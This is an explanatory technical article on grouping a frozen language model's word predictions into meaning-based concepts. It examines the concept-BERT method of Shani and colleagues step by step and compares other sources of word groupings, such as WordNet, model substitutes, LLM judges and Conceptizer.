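# Grouping a frozen language model's predictions into concepts, and whether this makes them more robust

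## Why group a language model's word predictions into concepts

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text or fill a gap in one. Most ideas can be worded in more than one way, and the model gives each wording its own probability. "Mom" and "mother" may both be good guesses for the same gap, but the model lists them separately, which splits the probability of a single idea between them. One possible remedy is to leave the trained model unchanged and group its predictions afterwards, so that words with the same meaning in the sentence share one score. In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) built a small system of this kind on top of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They call the groups concepts and report that the ranked concepts match human intuition better than BERT's ranked words do, and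 are more robust.

### Probabilities over tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To produce text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. Models that work from left to right like this are the most common.

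Strictly speaking, a language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is usually a whole word, often including the space before it, and capitalizing a word can change its token. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

For every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the network computes a score $z_v$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

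$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1, and one token's probability can rise only if others fall. A left-to-right model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the probability of a multi-token answer is the product of these probabilities.

BERT is a masked language model, which means it predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in a text at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals. The output is again a softmax, over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Seeing both sides helps when an informative word comes after the gap. In "I love eating ____ cones", a masked model can use "cones" to predict the missing word, which a left-to-right model can't do. However,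 each gap holds only one token, so the predictions for it can't include a two-word phrase.

### Several wordings of one idea

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named this splitting. A surface form is one particular wording of an idea, and surface forms compete because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose a model completes "I went to the parent teacher conference with my ____" with "son" at .25, "mom" at .20 and "mother" at .18 (the numbers are invented). "Mom" and "mother" express the same idea and have a combined probability of .38, but "son" ranks first because that .38 is split between two words.

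Splits of this size do occur. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) reports that after "practice the following sun" a base model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. The competing predictions can also be versions of the same word. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with ordinary next-token training whose five most probable continuations of "This word has appeared in 53" were all versions of "articles", singular or plural, with or without a capital, and with or without a space.

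How much harm this does depends on what the model is used for. It may do none when the model is generating text. Holtzman and colleagues point out that if most of the probability lies on acceptable wordings, a random draw will probably produce one of them.

The problem arises when a program ranks answers or picks from a fixed list. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as the options, the language model GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing, GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "Canada". Words that aren't on the list can also take probability from the right answer. In another example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". "Bathtub" isn't an option, but it still takes up probability because it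 is a much more common word for a suitable answer.

The general effect is a bias towards ideas with few paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it without grouping, by reweighting each option according to how likely its wording is in that kind of task, whatever the particular question. Grouping instead addresses the bias by combining different wordings of the same idea.

### Beyond synonyms

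Shani and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond synonyms like "mom" and "mother", which a good thesaurus could pair up. Their main example is the sentence "I can't get home for the holidays because of the ____." "Snow", "blizzard", "weather" and "slippery roads" all fit. They are not synonyms, since a blizzard is a storm, snow is what falls in it, and slippery roads are one of the results. But in this sentence they all give much the same reason, that bad weather has made driving dangerous.

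Whether "snow" and "blizzard" belong together depends on the sentence, so a fixed resource such as WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, cannot determine it in advance. In "I love eating ____ cones", the two words produce different meanings. Snow cones are a dessert of shaved ice, while blizzard cones, as far as Shani and colleagues could establish, were beak-shaped face masks from the 1930s.

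Even near-synonyms can replace each other only in some contexts. Zheng and Shani had a language model judge which words could replace "safety" in each of 25 sentences without changing the meaning. It accepted "security" in 22 of them but rejected it after "practice the following sun", where it accepted "protection". These judgments come from a model rather than human readers, but most English speakers would probably agree with that rejection.

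Grouping by context also produces groups with members that fit the sentence poorly. For the holidays sentence, the system of Shani and colleagues grouped "blizzard", "cold", "temperature", "snowfall", "weather" and "snow". These words are clearly related, but "I can't get home because of the temperature" is a strange thing to write, and Shani and colleagues concede that some members look less natural outside the group. The group could not include "slippery roads" because BERT was filling a single gap with a single token.

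### What "concept" means here

In these systems, a concept is a set of completions that express the same idea in a given context, where a completion is any word or phrase the model proposes. Shani and colleagues consider only single-token completions. Their task is to take a sentence with a gap and return a ranked list of concepts $C_1, \dots, C_N$, each a non-empty set of tokens. A set may have just one member, so a word forms a concept by itself if no other completion expresses the same idea.

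This definition is loose about what counts as "the same idea". Iyer and colleagues group "mom", "mommy" and "mother" under one concept, MOTHER, and add that "father" may count as part of a broader concept, PARENT, depending on context. In Shani and colleagues' example, the top group for the parent-teacher sentence contains "mom", "mother" and also "dad". That grouping is reasonable for working out what sort of person came along, but wrong for working out which parent it was. No level of detail is correct for every purpose, and a coarse grouping loses distinctions that were in the model's own list.

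Psychologists and philosophers use the word "concept" for something larger. Concepts are "the building blocks of thoughts", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005), and people depend on them to categorise, infer, remember, learn and decide. For example, someone who has the concept of a restaurant can walk into an unfamiliar one and expect a menu and a waiter. Researchers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists now usually treat concepts as mental representations rather than, for instance, abilities.

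The set containing "snow" and "blizzard" doesn't support that kind of inference, because it holds no information about what blizzards do and lasts for only one sentence. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) describes human concepts as stable across encounters and individuals, and as parts that people can combine into new wholes, whereas the sets here are designed to change with the sentence. The difference may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the 2023 study cites psychological work that also treats human concepts as flexible and sensitive to context. Still, a system that returns a group of words hasn't necessarily acquired a concept in the psychologist's sense, and researchers would have to ask people to find out whether its groups resemble the ones people would form.

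### A layer on top of a frozen model

A concept layer collects candidate completions from a frozen model, which is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed, then groups them by meaning and scores each group. This can change which words count as one answer and the order in which ideas appear. The layer adds no knowledge about the world, so it can't produce a sensible concept if BERT proposes no sensible words for a gap.

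Several other lines of research also use the term "concepts". Some researchers look for concepts inside the network, using tools such as sparse autoencoders. These break the network's internal activity into a large number of features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. Such a feature is a pattern in the numbers the network computes, not a list of interchangeable words. Shani reports that only a fraction of the features consistently recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

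The boundary is not exact, because the BERT system decides which words are alike using contextual embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. So it needs some access to the network's internals and, as Shani and colleagues acknowledge, cannot run on a model that exposes only its completions. But its output is still a set of words that anyone can read and object to.

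Other researchers change how the model is trained, which alters its parameters, whereas a concept layer leaves them unchanged. The method in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) rewards a model for any wording that fits, so that "attached", "put" and "installed" all count as correct where the original text had "placed". The models of Iyer and colleagues and of Zheng and Shani are also trained on several alternatives for a word. Zheng and Shani's models still output probabilities for single tokens after training, so one could in principle add a concept layer to them too.

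Methods that introduce concepts after training, when the model makes a prediction, form one of the smaller categories in Shani's survey of where concepts can enter a language model. They are practical because they require no retraining, though their extra steps make each prediction slower.

### Two claims that need separate tests

Shani and colleagues claim that their layer's ranking agrees better with people's judgement of which completions make sense, and that its predictions are more robust. Robustness can mean many things, but the meaning of most practical interest is that predictions change little under a perturbation. A perturbation is a small change to the input, such as a typo or a paraphrase, that should not change the right answer.

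Surface form competition directly affects agreement with people. It lowers the ranking of ideas that have many wordings, while people who judge whether an answer makes sense have no reason to mark it down for having synonyms. The link to perturbations is less direct. Holtzman and colleagues treat a model's sensitivity to the wording of its input as a different problem from competition among the wordings of its output. Grouping acts on the output, so it can steady the predictions only to the extent that a changed input moves probability among words in the same group.

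Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, constructs an example in which rewording a prompt shifts probability between two phrases with the same meaning. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. With one version of the prompt, their probabilities are .45 and .15. With a reworded prompt that carries the same information, they are .20 and .40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the urgent assessment is .60 both times.

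If the groups stay fixed and a group's score is the sum of its members' probabilities, gains and losses inside a group cancel, so the total change across groups can never exceed the total change across words. But the top-ranked concept can still change when the top-ranked wording does not. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that two wordings of idea A have probabilities of .30 and .22, and the only wording of idea B has .48. Grouped, A leads by .52 to .48. If a typo changes the three probabilities to .28, .20 and .52, B's wording is still the most probable, but the leading concept switches from A to B, so the grouped answer is less stable in this example. If the layer forms new groups for every input, the typo may change the groups too.

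A grouped prediction can also be stable without being accurate or useful. A layer that put every completion into one concept would give that concept a score of 1 whatever the input, and would be useless. Dixon's .60 may also be inaccurate even if it is stable. It is the sum of the model's probabilities for the phrases, while the actual chance that the patient needs urgent attention, given the same evidence, might be nearer .51. Dixon therefore tests whether the grouped figures are accurate separately from whether they stay stable under rewording. A layer could also order completions much as people do on clean sentences, then regroup them badly after a single misspelling. Human ratings of completions for unaltered sentences can therefore support the claim that the layer agrees with people, but they don't test whether it is robust to perturbations.

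## Building concepts from BERT's predictions, step by step

Shani and colleagues call their system concept-BERT. Given a sentence with a gap, it collects the words BERT predicts for the gap in several wordings of the sentence, groups those words by their contextual embeddings, and ranks the groups. The example is again "I went to the parent teacher conference with my ____."

Shani and colleagues use BERT-base-uncased, a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so "Mom" and "mom" are already the same token. They chose their procedure's settings using 63 sentences, separate from the 100 they used to evaluate it. The paper's appendix lists most of these settings, but a few are missing or ambiguous, so reproducing the system exactly also requires their published code.

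### Collecting words from several versions of the sentence

BERT's predictions depend partly on how a sentence is phrased, so Concept-BERT also runs BERT on paraphrases and keeps the words that come up repeatedly.

Wordtune, a rewriting tool from the company AI21, supplies the paraphrases. The program first fills the gap, presumably because a rewriting tool needs a complete sentence. It uses BERT's most probable completion that isn't a stop word (a very common word like "the" or "it") or a fragment of a word. According to the appendix, it also skips any word of three letters or fewer, a rule the main text doesn't mention. In this example, that rule would exclude "mom", "dad" and "son".

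Suppose the program chooses "mother". Wordtune then receives "I went to the parent teacher conference with my mother" and might return "My mother and I went to the parent teacher conference" (an invented paraphrase). The program looks for "mother" in the new sentence and replaces it with a gap, which gives "My ____ and I went to the parent teacher conference". If it can't find the word, it discards the paraphrase, even a good one in which Wordtune changed "mother" to "mom".

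The original sentence and the usable paraphrases make up $M$ versions. BERT runs on each version, and the program records the 100 most probable completions for each. It then drops every word that appears on fewer than half of the $M$ lists. This is meant to remove words that suit only one phrasing and keep those that suit the situation.

The filter's strictness depends on $M$, for which the paper gives no typical value. With one or two versions, every listed word passes, because appearing on one list is enough. With three or more, the filter can remove words, and it would remove all of them if no word appeared on more than one list. At most 200 words can survive, because the lists have $100M$ places in total and each surviving word takes up at least $M/2$ of them.

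### Representing each word in its sentence

Next, to find which of the surviving words are alike, the program puts each word into the gap in the original sentence and runs BERT on the completed sentence. It then takes the vector of 768 numbers at that word's position from the last hidden layer, just before the stage that computes scores for the vocabulary.

Every word, including those BERT proposed only for the paraphrases, goes into the same sentence, so any difference between two vectors comes from the words themselves and how they interact with that sentence. This step also makes the groups depend on context, since "snow" has one vector in the sentence about the holidays and a different one in "I love eating ____ cones".

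### Reducing 768 numbers to 10

Before grouping the words, concept-BERT shortens their vectors in two stages. Shani and colleagues used scikit-learn, a free Python library, for both stages and the steps that follow. The first stage uses principal component analysis (PCA) to go from 768 dimensions to 100. PCA describes each point by its position along a small number of new axes, which are the directions of maximum variance in the data, according to scikit-learn's *PCA* page.

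PCA probably does very little here. Any $n$ points lie in a space of at most $n-1$ dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. If 100 words remain after filtering, 100 axes are enough to preserve all the distances between them. PCA can discard information only if more than 101 words remain.

If fewer than 100 words survive, the step as described fails. Debian's copy of scikit-learn's PCA code, *_pca.py*, stops with an error when more axes are requested than there are points. This could easily happen. For example, if the lists for three versions of a sentence share 60 words and otherwise have nothing in common, only those 60 words survive, and they can't have 100 principal components. The paper doesn't explain what the program does in this case. A simple fix is to request 100 axes or as many as there are words, whichever is smaller, which would lose no information.

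The second stage uses t-SNE to go from 100 dimensions to 10. People mostly use t-SNE to draw two-dimensional pictures of complicated data. For each pair of points $i$ and $j$, it computes a number $p_{ij}$ that is high if the points are close neighbours in the original data, and a matching number $q_{ij}$ from their positions in the new, smaller space. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, like probabilities. The algorithm then moves the points in the new space to make the following sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as it can:

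$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is heavy when close neighbours end up far apart, because $p_{ij}$ is then large and $q_{ij}$ small. It is much lighter when two distant points end up fairly close. t-SNE therefore tends to keep neighbours together but represents larger distances less reliably.

A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Concept-BERT sets it to 10, while the library's default is 30. scikit-learn's *TSNE* page suggests values between 5 and 50 and warns that different values can give significantly different results. Perplexity must also be smaller than the number of points, so at least 11 words must pass the filter. The starting positions can affect the result too. Concept-BERT takes them from PCA, which is usually more stable than starting at random. It also uses the slower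 "exact" version of the algorithm. The faster approximate version wouldn't work here because the code in Debian's *_t_sne.py* limits it to three dimensions.

### Whether t-SNE distorts the groups

The next step groups words by how far apart they are after t-SNE, so any distortion affects the concepts directly. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives three examples of misleading output. In one, the plot shows two clear clusters even though the original points are all nearly the same distance from each other. In another, data that divides easily into two clusters, except for one deliberately placed point, appears as a shapeless blob. In the last, the plot shows two well-separated clusters but misrepresents a third of the data, which lay outside them. Errors like these could give concept-BERT groups that BERT's vectors don't support, or hide groups that they do support.

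Better settings may not solve the problem. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes many cases in which t-SNE fails to show clusters in the data. Other settings and optimisation methods did not help, because a plot with a lower value of the sum above can show the clusters less well.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) also supports using t-SNE, by proving that it can recover clusters that are well separated to begin with. But words that all fit the same gap probably don't form such clusters. "Mother", "parents" and "family" overlap in meaning, so there may be no clear space between them for t-SNE to preserve.

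It is hard to tell how much damage this does. The distortion may be milder than in a typical two-dimensional plot, because ten dimensions leave more room. Shani and colleagues also found the groups fairly coherent when they measured word similarity with word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Mean similarity was .41 within groups and .12 between groups, compared with .22 among BERT's ten most probable words. However, they report no comparison with groups formed from the original 768-dimensional vectors, so we can't tell from these figures whether t-SNE helped or did harm. With at most 200 words to group, the full vectors would be manageable, so it would be easy to test the method without t-SNE.

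### Merging words into groups

Concept-BERT forms its groups by agglomerative clustering. Each word starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, with single words at the bottom and larger, more general groups higher up. For the parent-teacher sentence, one group near the bottom contains "mom", "mother" and "dad", and another contains "parents" and "family". The node at the top corresponds roughly to "family member".

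The program has to stop merging at some level, and Shani and colleagues set the limit at a cosine distance of 0.45. The cosine distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ depends only on the angle between them:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The limit of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. A lower limit would give more, narrower concepts. Shani and colleagues chose this kind of clustering because it allows concepts at different levels of detail, which people also use.

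The appendix doesn't specify the linkage, which is the rule for measuring the distance between groups once they contain several words. It gives the value as "linkage", which isn't a valid option. scikit-learn's *AgglomerativeClustering* page lists four options. The default, "ward", works only with ordinary straight-line distance, so concept-BERT must have used one of the other three. "Single" linkage uses the distance between the closest members of two groups, "complete" uses the distance between the furthest members, and "average" uses the mean distance over all pairs.

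The choice of linkage rule can change the concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance is .25 between "mother" and "parents", .30 between "parents" and "family", and .80 between "mother" and "family". "Mother" and "parents" merge first under every rule. With single linkage, "family" is then .30 from the pair and joins it. With average linkage it is .55 away, and with complete linkage .80, so it stays out under both. Single linkage can therefore build long chains in which neighbouring words are similar but the words at the two ends are not.

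Cosine distance is also an odd match for t-SNE, which arranges points by straight-line distance. In two dimensions, the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 units apart but have a cosine distance of 0, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. The points (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are only 0.2 units apart but have the largest possible cosine distance, 2. So two words that t-SNE placed side by side near the origin can end up in different groups. The position of the origin is also arbitrary in t-SNE, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them or the sum that t-SNE minimises. It does change the angles on which the grouping depends. Clustering by straight-line distance would avoid both problems, although the limit of 0.45 would then need replacing.

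Each input sentence also has its own t-SNE map, and every word on a map influences the positions of the others. A small change to the sentence may add or remove a few words on the map and so move the rest, including words whose own vectors hardly changed.

### Ranking the groups

The last step gives each group $C$ a weight and sorts the groups from highest to lowest:

$$\text{weight}(C) = 0.7 \max_{t \in C} p(t) + 0.3 \max_{t \in C} r(t)$$

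Here $p(t)$ is BERT's softmax probability for the word $t$, and $r(t)$ measures how often $t$ appeared in the top 100 across the versions of the sentence. The two maxima can come from different words. Shani and colleagues use the highest probability in the group to avoid the problems of surface form competition. They add the count to make the ranking more robust, reasoning that a word that keeps appearing is probably very relevant.

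The paper doesn't give the scale of $r(t)$. It could be the number of versions or the share of them, and the difference is large. Take the invented probabilities from earlier, .25 for "son", .20 for "mom" and .18 for "mother", and suppose there are five versions. "Mom" appears in the top 100 for all five, "mother" for four and "son" for three. If $r(t)$ is a share, the weights are:

$$\text{weight}(\{\text{mom, mother}\}) = 0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.44$$

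$$\text{weight}(\{\text{son}\}) = 0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.355$$

The group with "mom" and "mother" now ranks above "son", but only because of the count. If "son" had also appeared in all five lists, its weight would be .475 and it would still come first. The formula uses only the .20 for "mom", whereas summing the group's values would give .38.

If $r(t)$ is instead the number of versions in which $t$ appears, the weights become 1.64 and 1.075. Each extra appearance then adds 0.3 to a weight, as much as an increase of 0.43 in probability. With shares and five versions, an extra appearance adds only 0.06, as much as an increase of about 0.09 in probability. The share seems the more sensible reading, because with plain counts the probability would have little effect despite its weight of 0.7.

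Even with shares, the count largely determines the order further down the list. Two groups whose best words both have probabilities below .01 can differ by at most .007 in the first term, so a single extra appearance outweighs that difference. It is also unclear whether $p(t)$ comes from the original sentence alone or from all the versions, which could change the order of groups with equal counts.

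All this makes it hard to tell whether human annotators preferred concept-BERT's ranking to BERT's because of the grouping or because concept-BERT runs BERT on several paraphrases. One could check by applying the same formula to single words, using the paraphrases and counts but forming no groups. If that ranking were as good as concept-BERT's, the benefit would come from the paraphrases. Shani and colleagues don't report this comparison.

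### The paraphraser as an outside source

Shani and colleagues describe their method as working "without any further training or external data". It needs no further training, and no dictionary or synonym database determines the groups. But Wordtune is a separate trained model, and it adds information about which sentences mean the same thing. That information affects which words pass the filter and how high their groups rank. It has no direct effect on the vectors, which come from BERT and the original sentence.

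The paraphrases may also contain errors. If Wordtune changes the meaning of a sentence, BERT will predict words for a different situation, and these will count as much as its predictions for the original. Shani and colleagues list Wordtune among the possible sources of noise. They write that they regularly checked samples from the automatic steps and found the quality satisfactory, but they give no error rate.

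A poor choice of filler could do similar damage. Wordtune receives the sentence with BERT's best guess already filled in, so it may produce wordings that suit that guess better than the alternatives. The paraphrases would then be less independent of BERT's first prediction than they appear.

Relying on Wordtune also makes the system harder to reproduce. The appendix shows that the program used a private access key to send sentences to an experimental AI21 service. If AI21 changes or withdraws the service, the same code will return different paraphrases or none. Another paraphrasing model could replace it, but the surviving words and their counts would probably change.

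### Cost and access

BERT ranks words for a gap in a single run. Concept-BERT needs one run for each version of the sentence and another for each surviving word, because each word's vector has to come from a sentence that contains it. Five versions and 100 surviving words would require 105 runs, plus the request to Wordtune and the steps that reduce and cluster the vectors.

Shani and colleagues describe the result as "somewhat slower" than BERT and note that many of these operations can run in parallel, but they report no timings. BERT is small enough that processing a hundred short sentences takes little computation, and they can all run in one batch. With a much larger model, a hundred extra runs for every gap could add a lot of computation.

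The access requirements are harder to avoid. The program needs the probabilities of at least 100 completions and the internal vector for each one. Anyone running an open model can get both, but many commercial interfaces return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. The vectors could come from a second, open model, but the groups would then reflect which completions have similar vectors in that model, and the system would depend on another outside component.

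The method may also work less well on models that read from left to right. Shani and colleagues call it model-agnostic, but they tested it only on BERT. In a left-to-right model, the vector for a word reflects only that word and the ones before it. The vector for "snow" in "I love eating snow cones" would not reflect "cones", so the grouping could not take it into account.

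## Deciding which words belong together

Concept-BERT groups words whose contextual embeddings are close together. A concept layer could instead take its groups from a dictionary, from the substitutes that a language model proposes for a word, or from an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two wordings mean the same. These sources often give different groups because they measure different things. A dictionary lists what a word can mean, embedding distance shows how similar two words are, and a substitute is any word that fits the same place. A judge can assess whether one word can replace another in a particular sentence, which is what matters for a concept layer, but its answers aren't always consistent.

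### Dictionaries

WordNet sorts words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. People compiled these sets by hand, so they are easy to read and check.

Many words have no useful entry, though. Zheng and Shani collected 172,925 nouns, verbs and adjectives from educational web pages and found single-word synonyms in WordNet for only 20.7% of them. Some of the rest, such as "insulin", probably have no real synonyms. Other words have meanings that are too new for WordNet. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021) point out in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* that WordNet lists six meanings for "Corona", none of which is the coronavirus.

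Where WordNet does have entries, they often make finer distinctions than a task needs. Amrami and Goldberg (2019), in *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction*, note that it separates "dark" describing skin from "dark" describing objects such as trousers, and that even experts often struggle to choose between its senses. When they translated the 399 WordNet senses in a standard test into those of the New Oxford American Dictionary, only 205 remained, though they couldn't translate all 399.

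A dictionary also lists synonyms for every meaning of a word, so something else has to pick the meaning that fits the sentence. Iyer and colleagues prepared one version of their training data with synonyms from WordNet and another with synonyms proposed by a language model that was given the sentence. They describe both as imperfect, because WordNet's synonyms don't depend on context and the language model can introduce its own biases and inconsistencies. For example, they give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake", which would fit a sentence about snacks but not one about a wedding.

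### Distances between contextual embeddings

Contextual embeddings take the sentence into account without needing a list of meanings, and they cover any word the model can process. However, a short distance between two words shows only that they are similar, and similar words can have different meanings. "Mother" and "dad" are similar in almost every respect except gender. This is probably why the top group for the parent-teacher sentence contains both, and lowering the distance limit might split "mom" from "mother" before it separates "dad" from them.

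Vectors are also hard to read and take up a lot of space. Eyal and colleagues estimate that storing one for each relevant word in the English Wikipedia would take more than 8 terabytes. Storing the five best substitutes at each position takes less than 20 gigabytes. Storage hardly matters for a layer like concept-BERT, which handles one sentence and then discards its vectors, but it matters when building groups from a large collection of text.

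Storing a word's substitutes gives a program readable labels for the word's different meanings, which vectors alone don't provide. For example, if someone searches for "Oracle" and means the prophet rather than the software company, the program can offer a choice between "IBM, Sun, Microsoft" and "Prophet, Temple, Queen".

### Substitutes that a model proposes

Word sense induction sorts the occurrences of a word by meaning without a ready-made list of meanings. One approach relies on a language model's tendency to propose the same replacements for two occurrences of "bass" when they have the same meaning. Amrami and Goldberg (2018), in *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns*, used a pair of models to propose replacements, one reading the text before the word and the other the text after it.

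For each occurrence, their program builds 20 small sets of substitutes, drawing four words at random from each model's predictions for every set. It reduces the words to their dictionary forms, so that "booked" and "booking" count as one, and gives less weight to words that turn up in many sets. It then clusters all the sets into seven groups. Suppose 15 of the 20 sets for one occurrence of "bass" fall into the fish group and 5 into the music group. That occurrence is then 75% fish. This allows for ambiguous sentences, like "Bass scales are the worst".

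A model that isn't given the word it is replacing can predict words unrelated to it. For example, "running" could replace "oranges" in "the doctor recommends oranges for your health". Amrami and Goldberg therefore had the model predict the next word after "the doctor recommends oranges and", because "and" usually joins things of the same kind. BERT's input includes the original word, but its predictions are still sometimes unrelated to it, such as "eyes" for "dogs" in "my dogs are brown". Amrami and Goldberg's 2019 version also has BERT fill the gap in "my dogs (or even ____) are brown", and averages the two sets of scores.

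Eyal and colleagues simplified the method enough to apply it to all of English Wikipedia for less than $150. They ran BERT once per sentence and kept the five most probable substitutes at each position. For each of 16,081 words, they took up to 1,000 occurrences and linked any two substitutes that BERT had proposed for the same occurrence. They then used an algorithm to find clusters of substitutes with many links to each other and few to the rest. They treated each cluster as a sense of the word, which gave about three senses per word on average.

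"Bass" has five clusters, which roughly correspond to the instrument, the low register, the fish, the singing voice and the drum and bass genre. To label a new occurrence, the program compares its five substitutes with the words in each cluster. If the substitutes are "tenor", "baritone", "lead", "opera" and "soprano", it chooses the singing voice cluster.

That example also shows why substitutes make poor synonyms. "Tenor" and "soprano" are good evidence that "bass" refers to a voice, but neither means "bass". Substitutes can even be opposites. For "sound" in "This is a sound idea, I like it", the model that read only the text after the word gave "bad" the highest probability (.12), followed by "good" (.09). With the "and" pattern, its top five predictions no longer included "bad".

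Amrami and Goldberg also checked their BERT clusters by hand and found that most errors came from splitting one sense in two, merging different senses, or grouping words by topic rather than meaning. Mistakes in BERT's predictions were much less of a problem. They could find these errors because every cluster came with a readable list of words.

A concept layer has to group different words rather than occurrences of one word, but it could use the same technique by putting each completion into the gap, collecting substitutes for it, and grouping completions whose substitutes overlap. It would still need a way to remove words like "tenor" and "soprano".

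### An LLM judge

Zheng and Shani use gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. It receives a sentence with one word marked and a list of candidates, and keeps those that could replace the word without changing the meaning or the grammar. Its instructions rule out opposites and broader or narrower terms, so it should not accept "dad" for "mother".

The same instructions would also break up some groups that Shani and colleagues wanted. "Weather" is a broader term than "snow", so a strict judge should keep the two apart in the sentence about the holidays. The wording of the instructions therefore determines how broad the concepts are, much as the distance limit does in concept-BERT.

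The judge is also inconsistent. Zheng and Shani run it three times on each occurrence and keep a candidate if at least one of the three answers includes it. By this rule, "security" was acceptable in 22 of the 25 occurrences of "safety". All three answers rejected it after "practice the following sun". But another sentence contains "requirements for safety assessment" twice, with no obvious difference in meaning, and "security" passed in one place, where a single answer included it, and failed in the other, where none did.

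The voting rule also affects which words pass. If Zheng and Shani had required two answers out of three, "security" would have passed in 20 occurrences instead of 22, and "care" in none instead of two. Their more lenient rule loses fewer borderline synonyms but lets in more doubtful ones. Three runs on 2.33 million occurrences also take a lot of computation, because a large model has to produce about 7 million answers.

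### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

Zheng and Shani's system, Conceptizer, combines several of these sources. It is designed for training models, but it first builds a fixed list of concepts that any model can share.

For each occurrence of a word, one language model generates replacements based on the sentence. A second language model and WordNet use only the word and its part of speech, so they supply synonyms for all its meanings. The judge then removes the candidates that don't fit, and the rest form the occurrence's pool. For "safety" in the sentence about the sun, the judge kept 3 of 43 candidates, namely "protection", "prevention" and "care".

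The program then merges pools that overlap, using two measures. For two sets of words $A$ and $B$, they are:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} \qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $|A \cap B|$ is the number of words in both sets and $|A \cup B|$ is the number of different words in the two sets combined. Suppose one set is {safety, protection, security} and the other is {protection, security, defence, shelter}. They share two words and contain five different words in all, so the Dice similarity is 4/7, or about .57, and the Jaccard similarity is 2/5, or .40. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, but Jaccard is lower whenever the overlap is partial.

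In the first round, the program groups the pools of a single word into senses, as long as their average Dice similarity is at least 0.15. Two pools of ten words each need to share only two words to reach this limit. Such a loose limit makes sense here because the pools belong to the same word and the judge's choices vary from one occurrence to the next. Each sense then gets a combined list of the word itself and everything in its pools.

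The second round merges senses of different words into concepts if their lists share at least two words and have a Jaccard similarity of at least 1/3. This is much stricter, since two lists of ten words must now share at least five. The program uses complete linkage, so every pair of senses in a concept must meet both requirements. Two senses of the same word never end up in the same concept.

Zheng and Shani obtained 9,061 concepts in this way from 88,367 occurrences of 5,939 common words. The concepts contain between 2 and 169 words, with a median of 20. Concept 1450, for example, combines a sense of "bulwark" with a sense of "defence". The two senses' lists have 44 and 53 words and share 25, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 25/72, or about .35. "Safety" is in this concept only because the judge accepted it as a replacement for "defence" in three occurrences. The concept also contains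 "fortress", "bunker" and "moat", so it is a poor match for advice about sunscreen.

One advantage of a fixed vocabulary for robustness is that a typo in the input can't move a word from one group to another, as it can when the layer forms new groups for every sentence. The drawback is that context affects the grouping only while the vocabulary is being built, so "safety" then belongs to the same concepts in every sentence.

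### From token probabilities to concept probabilities

A token can belong to several concepts. Conceptizer's formula divides its probability equally among them:

$$p(c) = \sum_v \omega(v,c)\, p(v)$$

If token $v$ belongs to concept $c$, the weight $\omega(v,c)$ is 1 divided by the number of concepts that $v$ belongs to. Otherwise, it is 0. Tokens that belong to no concept go into a leftover class, so the results still add up to 1.

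Zheng and Shani use this formula in training, but it also works on a frozen model as long as the model's full list of token probabilities is available. The only preparation is making a table that links each token to its concepts, with a separate table for each tokenizer.

Zheng and Shani use the sentence about the sun as an example, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, before any further training. The model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32.1% each. Both words belong to concept 1450, but "safety" belongs to 9 concepts in total and "protection" to 22.

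| Token | Probability | Number of concepts | Contribution to concept 1450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 32.1% | 9 | 3.57% |
| protection | 32.1% | 22 | 1.46% |
| the concept's 61 other tokens | | | 0.20% |
| total | | | 5.23% |

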